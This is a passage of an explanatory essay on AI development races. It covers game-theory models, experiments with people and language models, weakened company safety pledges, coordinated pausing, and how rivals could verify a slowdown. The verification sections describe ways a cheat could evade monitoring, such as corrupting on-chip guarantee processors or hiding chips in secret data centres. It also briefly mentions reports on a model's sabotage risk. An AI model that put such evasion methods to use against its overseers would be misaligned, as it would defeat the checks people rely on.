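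In most of the range of risk proposed for regulation, developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Up to a risk of 67%, a developer does better by being careless even if it is sure its rival will be careful. Between 67% and 78%, it would rather match a careful rival, as in an assurance game, but carelessness still spreads because a developer does badly when it is the only careful one.

In a long race, income along the way matters more than the prize. If customers often find out about careless work and turn to a careful rival, developers may then be careful even when the risk of a setback is so low that all would earn more by taking it. Han and colleagues think policy in such cases should encourage risk-taking rather than restrict it.

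In these recommendations, social welfare means the developers' average payoff. A 30% chance of a setback that ruins only the careless developer may be acceptable in exchange for faster progress, but the same chance of a disaster that kills bystanders would not be. Han and colleagues report that their results also hold when the competing developers share the setback, but this still leaves out harm to people outside the race.

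The models also differ in whether a company can protect itself by acting alone. In the 2019 model, a careful developer avoids the setback but probably loses the race, so if the danger is high enough, it will be careful whatever its rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind a racing rival loses its profits and is no safer. This model fits the disasters that the heads of AI companies warn about, such as losing control of a powerful system, while the 2019 model better fits ordinary failures, such as a faulty product that drives away its maker's customers.

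Competition among unequal developers may need less regulation than the 2019 model suggests. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) repeated the simulation in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, with developers arranged in networks. Little changed when every developer had the same number of rivals, but carelessness became much rarer, in both short and long races, when a few developers had many rivals and most had few. They conclude that regulators could influence a whole industry by focusing on its few well-connected developers. But their networks had about a thousand members, and only a handful of companies are competing to build the most capable AI, so the result may apply better to the wider industry that builds on those companies' models.

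### People in a short race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had adults play a version of this race for money. They recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and paired them at random. Each person played a company competing to develop a technology. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

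In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They could see each other's past choices and progress. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player with more steps won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a small amount each round, and unsafe development always paid more than safe development.

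Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If each player stuck to one choice throughout, their average earnings would be as follows.

| Maximum risk | Each player if both are safe | An unsafe player against a safe one | A safe player against an unsafe one | Each player if both are unsafe |
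|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, these payoffs form an assurance game. At 10%, unsafe play is better whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players even earn slightly more than two safe ones. But players could also mix safe and unsafe moves, which brought back the temptation to cheat. Against someone who was always safe, a single unsafe move won a nine-round race. At a maximum risk of 60%, that move carried less than a 7% chance of a setback and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 to about 103. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly test either game.

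Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, and the predictions failed. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it did not.

The researchers added the 10% group later, after participants' behaviour had departed from their original model. Its members chose unsafe development 64% of the time, which suggests that risk matters to some extent. But this group played months after the others and had a different mix of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of it, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the difference between the groups is no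 longer statistically clear.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players followed their rivals. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one, after accounting for the player's own last move and position in the race. This fits with each side speeding up because the other has, but it doesn't establish cause. The players in a pair had influenced each other since the first round, so an unsafe move by one could reflect something the other had done earlier.

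The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, a player was more likely to make an unsafe move the further behind they were. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just made an unsafe move and the rival a safe one, the estimate suggests the opposite, that players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested on new data.

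Whatever the cause, the experiment makes it less likely that companies race only because of their investors or the character of their leaders. Ordinary people with £2 at stake often chose the faster and riskier option too. The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that stronger warnings alone would slow a race, since raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no difference to their choices. But a company has staff who can work out how a higher risk would affect it, while a volunteer in a twenty-minute study may not bother.

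The experiment can't show that competition made people careless, because every participant had a rival. People working alone towards the same prize might have taken just as many risks. The experiment also doesn't show how companies would behave if they could talk to each other, sign an agreement or call in a regulator, none of which these players could do. And because a careless player endangered only their own winnings, it provides little evidence about Fudenberg and Koh's case, in which a firm's speed also endangers its rival and slowing down alone may protect no one.

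### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the two-player race with language models, AI systems that read and write text. It compared seven models with the people from the original experiment, using the first five rounds of each race. People chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were fairly cautious, at 22% and 33%.

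GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices hardly depended on the rival's last move, while people's choices mostly did. Claude Sonnet 5 responded mainly to its rival, as people did, but was far more cautious. Claude Opus 5 acted unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

Human participants also played in more varied ways than Claude Opus 5. A computer analysis sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, both of which began with both sides acting safely. A simulated industry made up of copies of one model would therefore miss much of the variety among real decision-makers.

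The models also responded strongly to instructions. Pham and colleagues told some of them to play executives with a greater or lesser appetite for risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest instruction than under the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's appetite for risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played. But this compares the effect of an instruction with that of a personality trait, and people told to act boldly might also have obeyed.

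It isn't clear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also shifted with the story told about the race and the letters that stood for safe and unsafe, even though the rules and rewards stayed the same. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they tested.

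## Why promises to slow down are hard to rely on

A company that is willing to slow down only if its rival does needs a reason to expect that the rival will. The rival's promise is a weak reason, because it doesn't change what the rival could gain by speeding up again later, and the company knows that.

### How a sincere promise fails

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who has second thoughts and would like to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner gladly promises to keep quiet. Both would be better off if the kidnapper could believe him, but once the prisoner is free he will have no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he talked, so the prisoner would have a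 reason to stay silent.

Political scientists call this the commitment problem. A promise is credible only if, when the time comes, the promiser will still have reason to keep it or someone will make them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon used the problem to explain why states fight wars that leave both worse off. Suppose one state is growing stronger than its neighbour. Both would prefer a peaceful settlement, but the rising state will be able to demand better terms later, and it can't bind itself not to. The declining state may attack while it still has the advantage, even if it believes its neighbour means well now.

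If a leading AI company slows down to let safety work keep up, its rivals will gain on it, though they may promise not to overtake it. Suppose one rival is far behind. It values mutual restraint at 4 and racing while the leader holds back at only 3, because racing would add to the danger and probably not bring victory. It therefore makes the promise sincerely. Once it has caught up, victory is within reach and racing while the leader holds back is worth 5, so it gains by breaking its promise even though its aims have not changed. If the leader foresees this, it has reason not to slow down.

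Time can also make a promise easier to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, growing danger turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, so a company that would have broken an agreement early might keep it later. A rival has to judge a promise by the promiser's payoffs on the day it falls due, and neither side can be sure of those in advance.

### When the threat of future racing is enough

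Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma in rounds, and each values a payoff in the next round at *w* times the same payoff now. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gets 5 instead of 4 in the current round, a gain of 1. It then gets 2 instead of 4 in every later round, a total loss valued today at 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

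Restraint holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain of 1, which requires

- *w* ≥ (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3.

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is the gap between racing alone and racing together. If a company with a *w* of 0.9 cheated, it would gain 1 now and lose 18 in later rounds, so it keeps its promise.

The AI race might not last long enough for future losses to deter cheating. Suppose each round has a 70% chance of ending the race, because someone wins outright or disaster strikes, and that what happens afterward doesn't depend on who cheated. The next round then has only a 30% chance of taking place, so its weight falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The later loss from cheating shrinks to 0.74, which is less than the immediate gain. Restraint holds only if the chance of the race ending in a given round is no higher than about 63%.

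A round in this calculation is the time a company can cheat before its rivals notice and respond. If rivals take a year to do so and the effective weight on the next year is 0.27, restraint fails. If they take six months, and the chance of the race ending is spread evenly over the year, the weight on the next six months is the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52. That is enough for restraint to hold, even though the companies are no more patient and the danger is the same.

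Even a high *w* doesn't guarantee restraint. If both companies always race, neither gains by holding back alone, so racing in every round is also an equilibrium. If they know which round will be the last, they will race in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. Since they will race in the last round whatever happens, the threat of racing then can't deter them from racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The threat of punishment may also be hard to believe, since both companies would do better to forgive a breach and hold back again. If cheating helps a company win the race outright, its rival may never get the chance to respond.

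A company that breaks a public pledge may also lose the goodwill of customers, employees and legislators. In the running example, a loss of more than 1 in the round when it cheats would be enough to deter it from cheating, however soon the race might end.

### What the companies promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

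OpenAI asked for no restraint in return, but its promise to step aside would apply when it was hardest to keep, with AGI perhaps two years away. OpenAI would also judge the rival's values and prospects itself and settle the details case by case, so it could decline to step aside without openly breaking its word. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause and a cap on its shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Of the two, only the cap would by itself reduce what OpenAI's investors could gain by racing.

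Sam Altman's newer statement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (2026), contains no such clause. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a rival. But OpenAI left the Charter on its website with the clause intact, so it isn't clear whether it has withdrawn the promise or only stopped repeating it.

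Other pledges concern what a company will do about its own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause if its models reached a given level of dangerous capability before it had adequate safeguards, such as filters against misuse and protection against theft. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, this version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, also allowed this if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would press the US government to regulate.

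OpenAI included a similar exception in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). Under the framework, the company would halt development of a model that reached a "Critical" level of capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could lower the safeguards it required if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones, because its own precautions would then do less to reduce the danger to the world. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm the rival's release rigorously, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

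The last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safety standards above the rival's, but they could be only slightly higher. If every other company adopted the same rule, the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for the whole industry. The condition about overall risk offers less protection than it seems to, because once one dangerous system is available, each further release may add only a little danger. Several companies could each correctly judge that their own release adds little, while their releases together add a lot.

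In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

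| What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has such a model, or soon will, and that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
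| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

These promises leave a large gap. Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is level with two competitors and one of them is careless, because it then has no lead and not every competitor is safe. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That leaves the decision to Anthropic when the time comes, so a rival can't count on a pause.

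Anthropic can also change the policy. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, and the company does not have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect. A rival that slowed down because it relied on the old version might get no warning.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June for the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. The companies' own documents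 support the finding for Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic gave up its general pledge, while OpenAI's 2025 framework kept a duty to halt but added a way to weaken it.

### The case for dropping a pledge that nobody else keeps

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued without strong protections, it wrote, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic gave up the pledge because it foresaw that keeping it might do more harm than breaking it, which is roughly what one would expect from the commitment problem.

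The argument is sound in some circumstances. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can reduce the risk by slowing down while it leads, but not once a racing rival is level with it. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits that result. But nearly any company can use the same argument. If two rivals each believe that they are the careful one, at least one of them is wrong, but both will refuse to step aside.

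A dispute from the same month shows how one company's refusal can fail. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and hours later OpenAI, which said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. But the refusal won Anthropic customers, and its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. The dispute was about how customers may use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about the pace of development.

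In an accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research organisation, describes its top level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The US government had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Anthropic had also hoped that passing a danger threshold would persuade others to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. Its models did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished.

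That ambiguity matters more when a threshold triggers an expensive response. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could require costly safeguards or even a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not use the doubt as an excuse to do nothing. Still, a rival could not have known whether this borderline judgement was honest or merely convenient.

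Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the third, partly because the second would have tempted the company to understate how much danger its models added. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they did not think dropping the pledge reduced safety much. But they list two real losses. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have hurt Anthropic's reputation more with the pledge in place, and a pause would have been a credible warning that might have led others to act.

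They also worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges in response. There is some evidence that companies copy each other's policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and it counts this as a success of the original policy. If one company's pledge can raise standards elsewhere, keeping it when others don't keep theirs does more good, and dropping it does more harm, than in a model of two firms whose behavior is fixed.

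Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the conditions they complain about. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Legislation would address the commitment problem because a company could not exempt itself from the law. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if no company can safely act alone, as Anthropic argues, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has.

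### Promising to slow down if others do

A company that promises "we will slow down if they do" avoids the worst outcome, in which it holds back alone. But two companies can make this promise, keep it and go on racing. If each waits for the other to slow down first, neither ever has to. Anthropic's second promise has this weakness. If every developer promised to contain the risk once all the others had done so, they could all keep their word by doing nothing.

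In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for AI developers to pause together. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They study the problem, put safeguards in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Because a failed test triggers the pause for every developer, none has to wait for another to go first.

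Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the plan, which differ in what holds developers to it. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers sign an agreement with one another. In the third, they hire the same auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett consider the idea promising but see practical and legal obstacles, above all competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes such pauses among the kinds of cooperation that fear of competition law may deter.

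Under this plan, a company that discovers a danger can report it without having to stop while its rivals continue, which removes Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone. But a company that hears about a rival's failed test faces the prisoner's dilemma again, because the rival has stopped and the company could get a payoff of 5 by secretly continuing. The plan also needs tests with clear results. If a model neither clearly passes nor clearly fails, like Anthropic's in biology, each developer would have to decide whether the others ought to stop.

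Game theorists have studied what conditional promises could achieve if nobody could break them. In *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues let two players make voluntary commitments before a game, and each commitment may depend on the other. A commitment that depends on the other player's conduct could lead to the endless waiting described above, but one that depends on the other player's commitment need not. For example, a company might sign this binding pledge: "I will hold back if you have signed this pledge, and otherwise I will race."

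If both companies sign, both hold back and get 4. If only one signs, both race and get 2, the same as without the pledge. Signing can therefore never hurt a company and may help it, even in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Kalai and colleagues proved more generally that, in any two-player game, suitable conditional commitments can support every achievable pair of average payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could secure against a hostile opponent. Here, that means any achievable pair in which both companies get at least 2.

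The proof assumes that each company's commitment takes effect exactly as written, so companies need to see only each other's pledges. A real AI company can publish a pledge and race in secret, or revise the pledge, so its rivals also have to observe what it does. Coordinated pausing likewise requires developers to know that the others report failed tests and that they really stop. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether the conditions of its own conditional promises are met, which limits how useful those promises are.

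### When each side binds itself to a demand

Kalai and colleagues' result also covers unfair bargains. Suppose one company binds itself to hold back 60% of the time if its rival always holds back, and to always race otherwise. If the rival accepts, the first company averages 4.4, because it gets 4 when both hold back and 5 when it races alone. The rival averages only 2.4, but it does better to accept because refusing would leave it with 2.

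Each company would therefore like to be the first to commit to racing unless the other always holds back. Schelling showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to compromise, since the other side must then concede or get nothing. He also warned that both sides may do this at once. If both companies did, neither would comply with the other's demand, and both would be bound to race.

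| | The rival stays flexible | The rival binds itself to the demand |
|---|---|---|
| The first company stays flexible | 4 to each | 2.4 to the first, 4.4 to the rival |
| The first company binds itself to the demand | 4.4 to the first, 2.4 to the rival | 2 to each |

Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A company should make the demand if it expects the other to stay flexible, and stay flexible if it expects a demand. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each makes the demand half the time. They then end up in a race a quarter of the time and average 3.2 each, although each would get 4 if both stayed flexible.

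In an AI race, companies might make incompatible demands about who leads after the slowdown. A leading company could declare that it will slow down only if its rivals stay a generation behind, while they declare that they will slow down only after catching up. The companies can back away from these demands as long as they can revise their pledges as easily as they do now. Binding pledges would solve the commitment problem but make such a deadlock permanent, so companies that want them would do better to negotiate the terms first and then bind themselves together.

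## How rivals can check that the other has slowed

A company that will slow down only if its rival does needs to know whether the rival has slowed. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, is easiest for large physical things such as data centres. It is harder to check what happens inside them, and the most revealing checks can expose what a company or state most wants to keep secret.

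### What an inspector would look for

Computing power is the most visible part of AI development. The chips that train advanced models come from a few factories, fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. But counting the chips doesn't show how they are being used. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a company at full speed that puts half of its computing power into research on stronger models and 5% into safety research, which leaves 45% for customers. The same chips can do all three jobs, so a company could claim to have moved everything to customers and safety while it secretly trained a new model.

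To check that a rival has slowed, an inspector would need records of training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Those records would still miss some progress. A company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments for its successor without outsiders seeing a new product. Researchers can also keep improving their methods during a pause. Counting them wouldn't show an inspector what they had worked out, so each side might save up ideas for a faster restart.

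Some parts of a safety standard are harder for rivals to check than others. A company can publish the results of a required test, but its rivals can't tell from them whether it tested the version it uses. Rivals can check the safeguards on a public product fairly easily, because anyone can try to get past them, but they can't see the safeguards on a model that only employees use, such as monitoring for misbehaviour.

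### When inspection reveals too much

Rivals may reject inspections that would work. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arms to assure its rival that it is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's own security. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how the base is guarded and where the permitted missiles are. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if it would save both of them the cost of an arms race.

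The prisoner's dilemma used so far can show where this happens. A company gets 5 if it races alone, 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, and its rival then races too. A cheat can expect 5 − 3*q*, so keeping the agreement is at least as good when *q* is 1/3 or more. Now suppose inspection also lowers a company's payoff by revealing secrets to its rival. The company will accept inspection only if that loss is at most 2, the difference between its payoffs when both hold back and when both race. If catching one cheat in three means giving away secrets worth 1, an agreement is possible, but if the secrets are worth 2.5, the company refuses and the race continues.

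Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in three cases: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. American and Soviet negotiators also disagreed over inspections for nuclear tests. The three cases account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries, but three is a small number, and a government that only wants to cheat also has reason to tell inspectors that its security is at stake.

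The most valuable secret in AI is often the file of numbers, called weights, that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies the file has the model. Training methods are valuable too, because a rival that learns them can skip months of work. An audit of a state's data centre might also show an enemy state how to sabotage it.

Companies already limit what outsiders see to protect commercial secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training among the things the company can't make public, because it is commercially sensitive. An agreement on pace would depend on that information. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade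 secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks.

### Why a pause gets harder to police

Inspectors also have to find a violation while the other side still has time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh showed that a long delay before detection can make an agreement to pace development fail. In Gan's model, the longer a pause lasts, the sooner violations must be detected for the agreement to hold.

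The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, not six. In a simplified version where the follower's own research has a constant speed *a*, diffusion closes a share *δ* of the gap each month and the gap is *G* at the start, the catch-up time is

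- ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*.

Faster research by the follower raises *a* and shortens this time. When both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in Gan's scenario they keep installing chips, and computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling computing power doubles research capacity, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement after two years has the same capability as on the first day but four times the research capacity, and it needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

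Gan then asks when both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter secret advances. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if they race. If monitoring exposes a secret advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing gives it 1 and waiting gives it only 0.6. Advancing secretly is no longer worthwhile when the chance of exposure is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

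Suppose monitoring would expose a secret advance at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the country has *w* months to respond. The chance of a finding in that time is 1 − e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. The pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does, so neither will accept monitoring above a rate of 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the country has at least 6.89 months to respond.

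| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed for deterrence | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can be sustained only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter a secret advance, but paying them would leave each country with less than the payoff of 1 it gets from a race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. After that, a country that cheated could no longer catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends, and the model's payoffs don't apply. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. A slow response also shortens cooperation, which ends at month 14.8 if the leader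 needs a month to restart after a finding.

These inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring himself. The dates depend heavily on the inputs. In the main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries pause and 40% if both race. In the scenario itself, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. When Gan uses the scenario's figures, the leader would at first rather wait than respond to a secret advance. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

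Being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss in the model. In the example, a follower that advanced throughout the 36 months would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. Advancing in secret therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack or coerce its rival.

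Deterrence in this model is also much weaker than governments might expect. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring. This would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, while a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race. A government that wants to be nearly certain of stopping a cheat might therefore reject inspections that would be enough to deter its rival.

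Rivals that are more alike, as leading AI companies may be, would need cheaper or better monitoring. If a follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. With Gan's other inputs, that is too little time for an agreement to begin, although one could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

Two changes to the agreement would help. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time in the model would stop falling. They could commit to the same safety research and let inspectors check it, which would make the pause safer and so worth more to both. In the main example, this second change would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

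Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses up but not the loss of secrets that worried Coe and Vaynman. Including that loss could make an agreement harder in two ways. Each country would lose more from every inspection, and leaked methods could help the follower catch up faster, which would require still more inspection. Gan finds that halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so leaks that increased diffusion would shorten it.

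### Counting chips and auditing data centres

The AI Futures Project's Plan A relies mainly on physical checks. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Research is also open to view, which would make ideas harder to hide but give away more secrets.

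Audits can catch a banned training run on declared chips, but not on chips that inspectors don't know about, so inspectors need to count chips from the factory onward. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. If a factory had made 100,000 chips and inspectors could find only 90,000, they would know to look for the rest. National intelligence agencies would also search for secret sites. Aarne and Petrie expect some unregistered chips to go undetected, but probably too few to stop the system from governing the most powerful models.

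Rivals need to do more than find violations. A US government assessment of START, a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, listed three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Chip counts help with the first. Gan argues that the success of a pause as long as Plan A's would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and verified safety commitments.

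### Checks built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie would also build some of the inspection into the hardware. Each AI chip would carry a "guarantee processor" inside a protective case. Others could use it to verify what the chip had done or would do. In principle, it could confirm that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or the training method. That would ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because a state could prove that it was complying without letting its rival look around.

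A cheat might corrupt the processors during manufacture, tamper with them later, move chips to a secret data centre or build chips without the processors. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a powerful model would take many compromised chips, while stealing a model from the system might take only one compromised chip. Hardware checks are therefore better suited to enforcing a limit on large training runs than to protecting model weights.

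Random testing is more likely to detect cheating when more chips are corrupted. Suppose inspectors take apart one finished chip in every thousand. The chance that they test at least one corrupted chip is under 10% if there are 100 of them, 63% (1 − 0.999^1000) if there are 1,000, and 95% if there are 3,000. If a state needed tens of thousands of corrupted chips for a secret training run, inspectors would almost certainly find some of them, as long as the tests can recognise a corrupted chip.

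Rivals would also have to trust the design. Some people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, and a state might expect similar tricks in a chip its rival designed. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. Engineers could probably adapt existing software and chip designs, but rivals may have to develop a new protective case together. States would still have to track powerful chips made without these processors. The older methods of counting and visiting are therefore more practical for a slowdown in the near future.

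### Testing a rival's models

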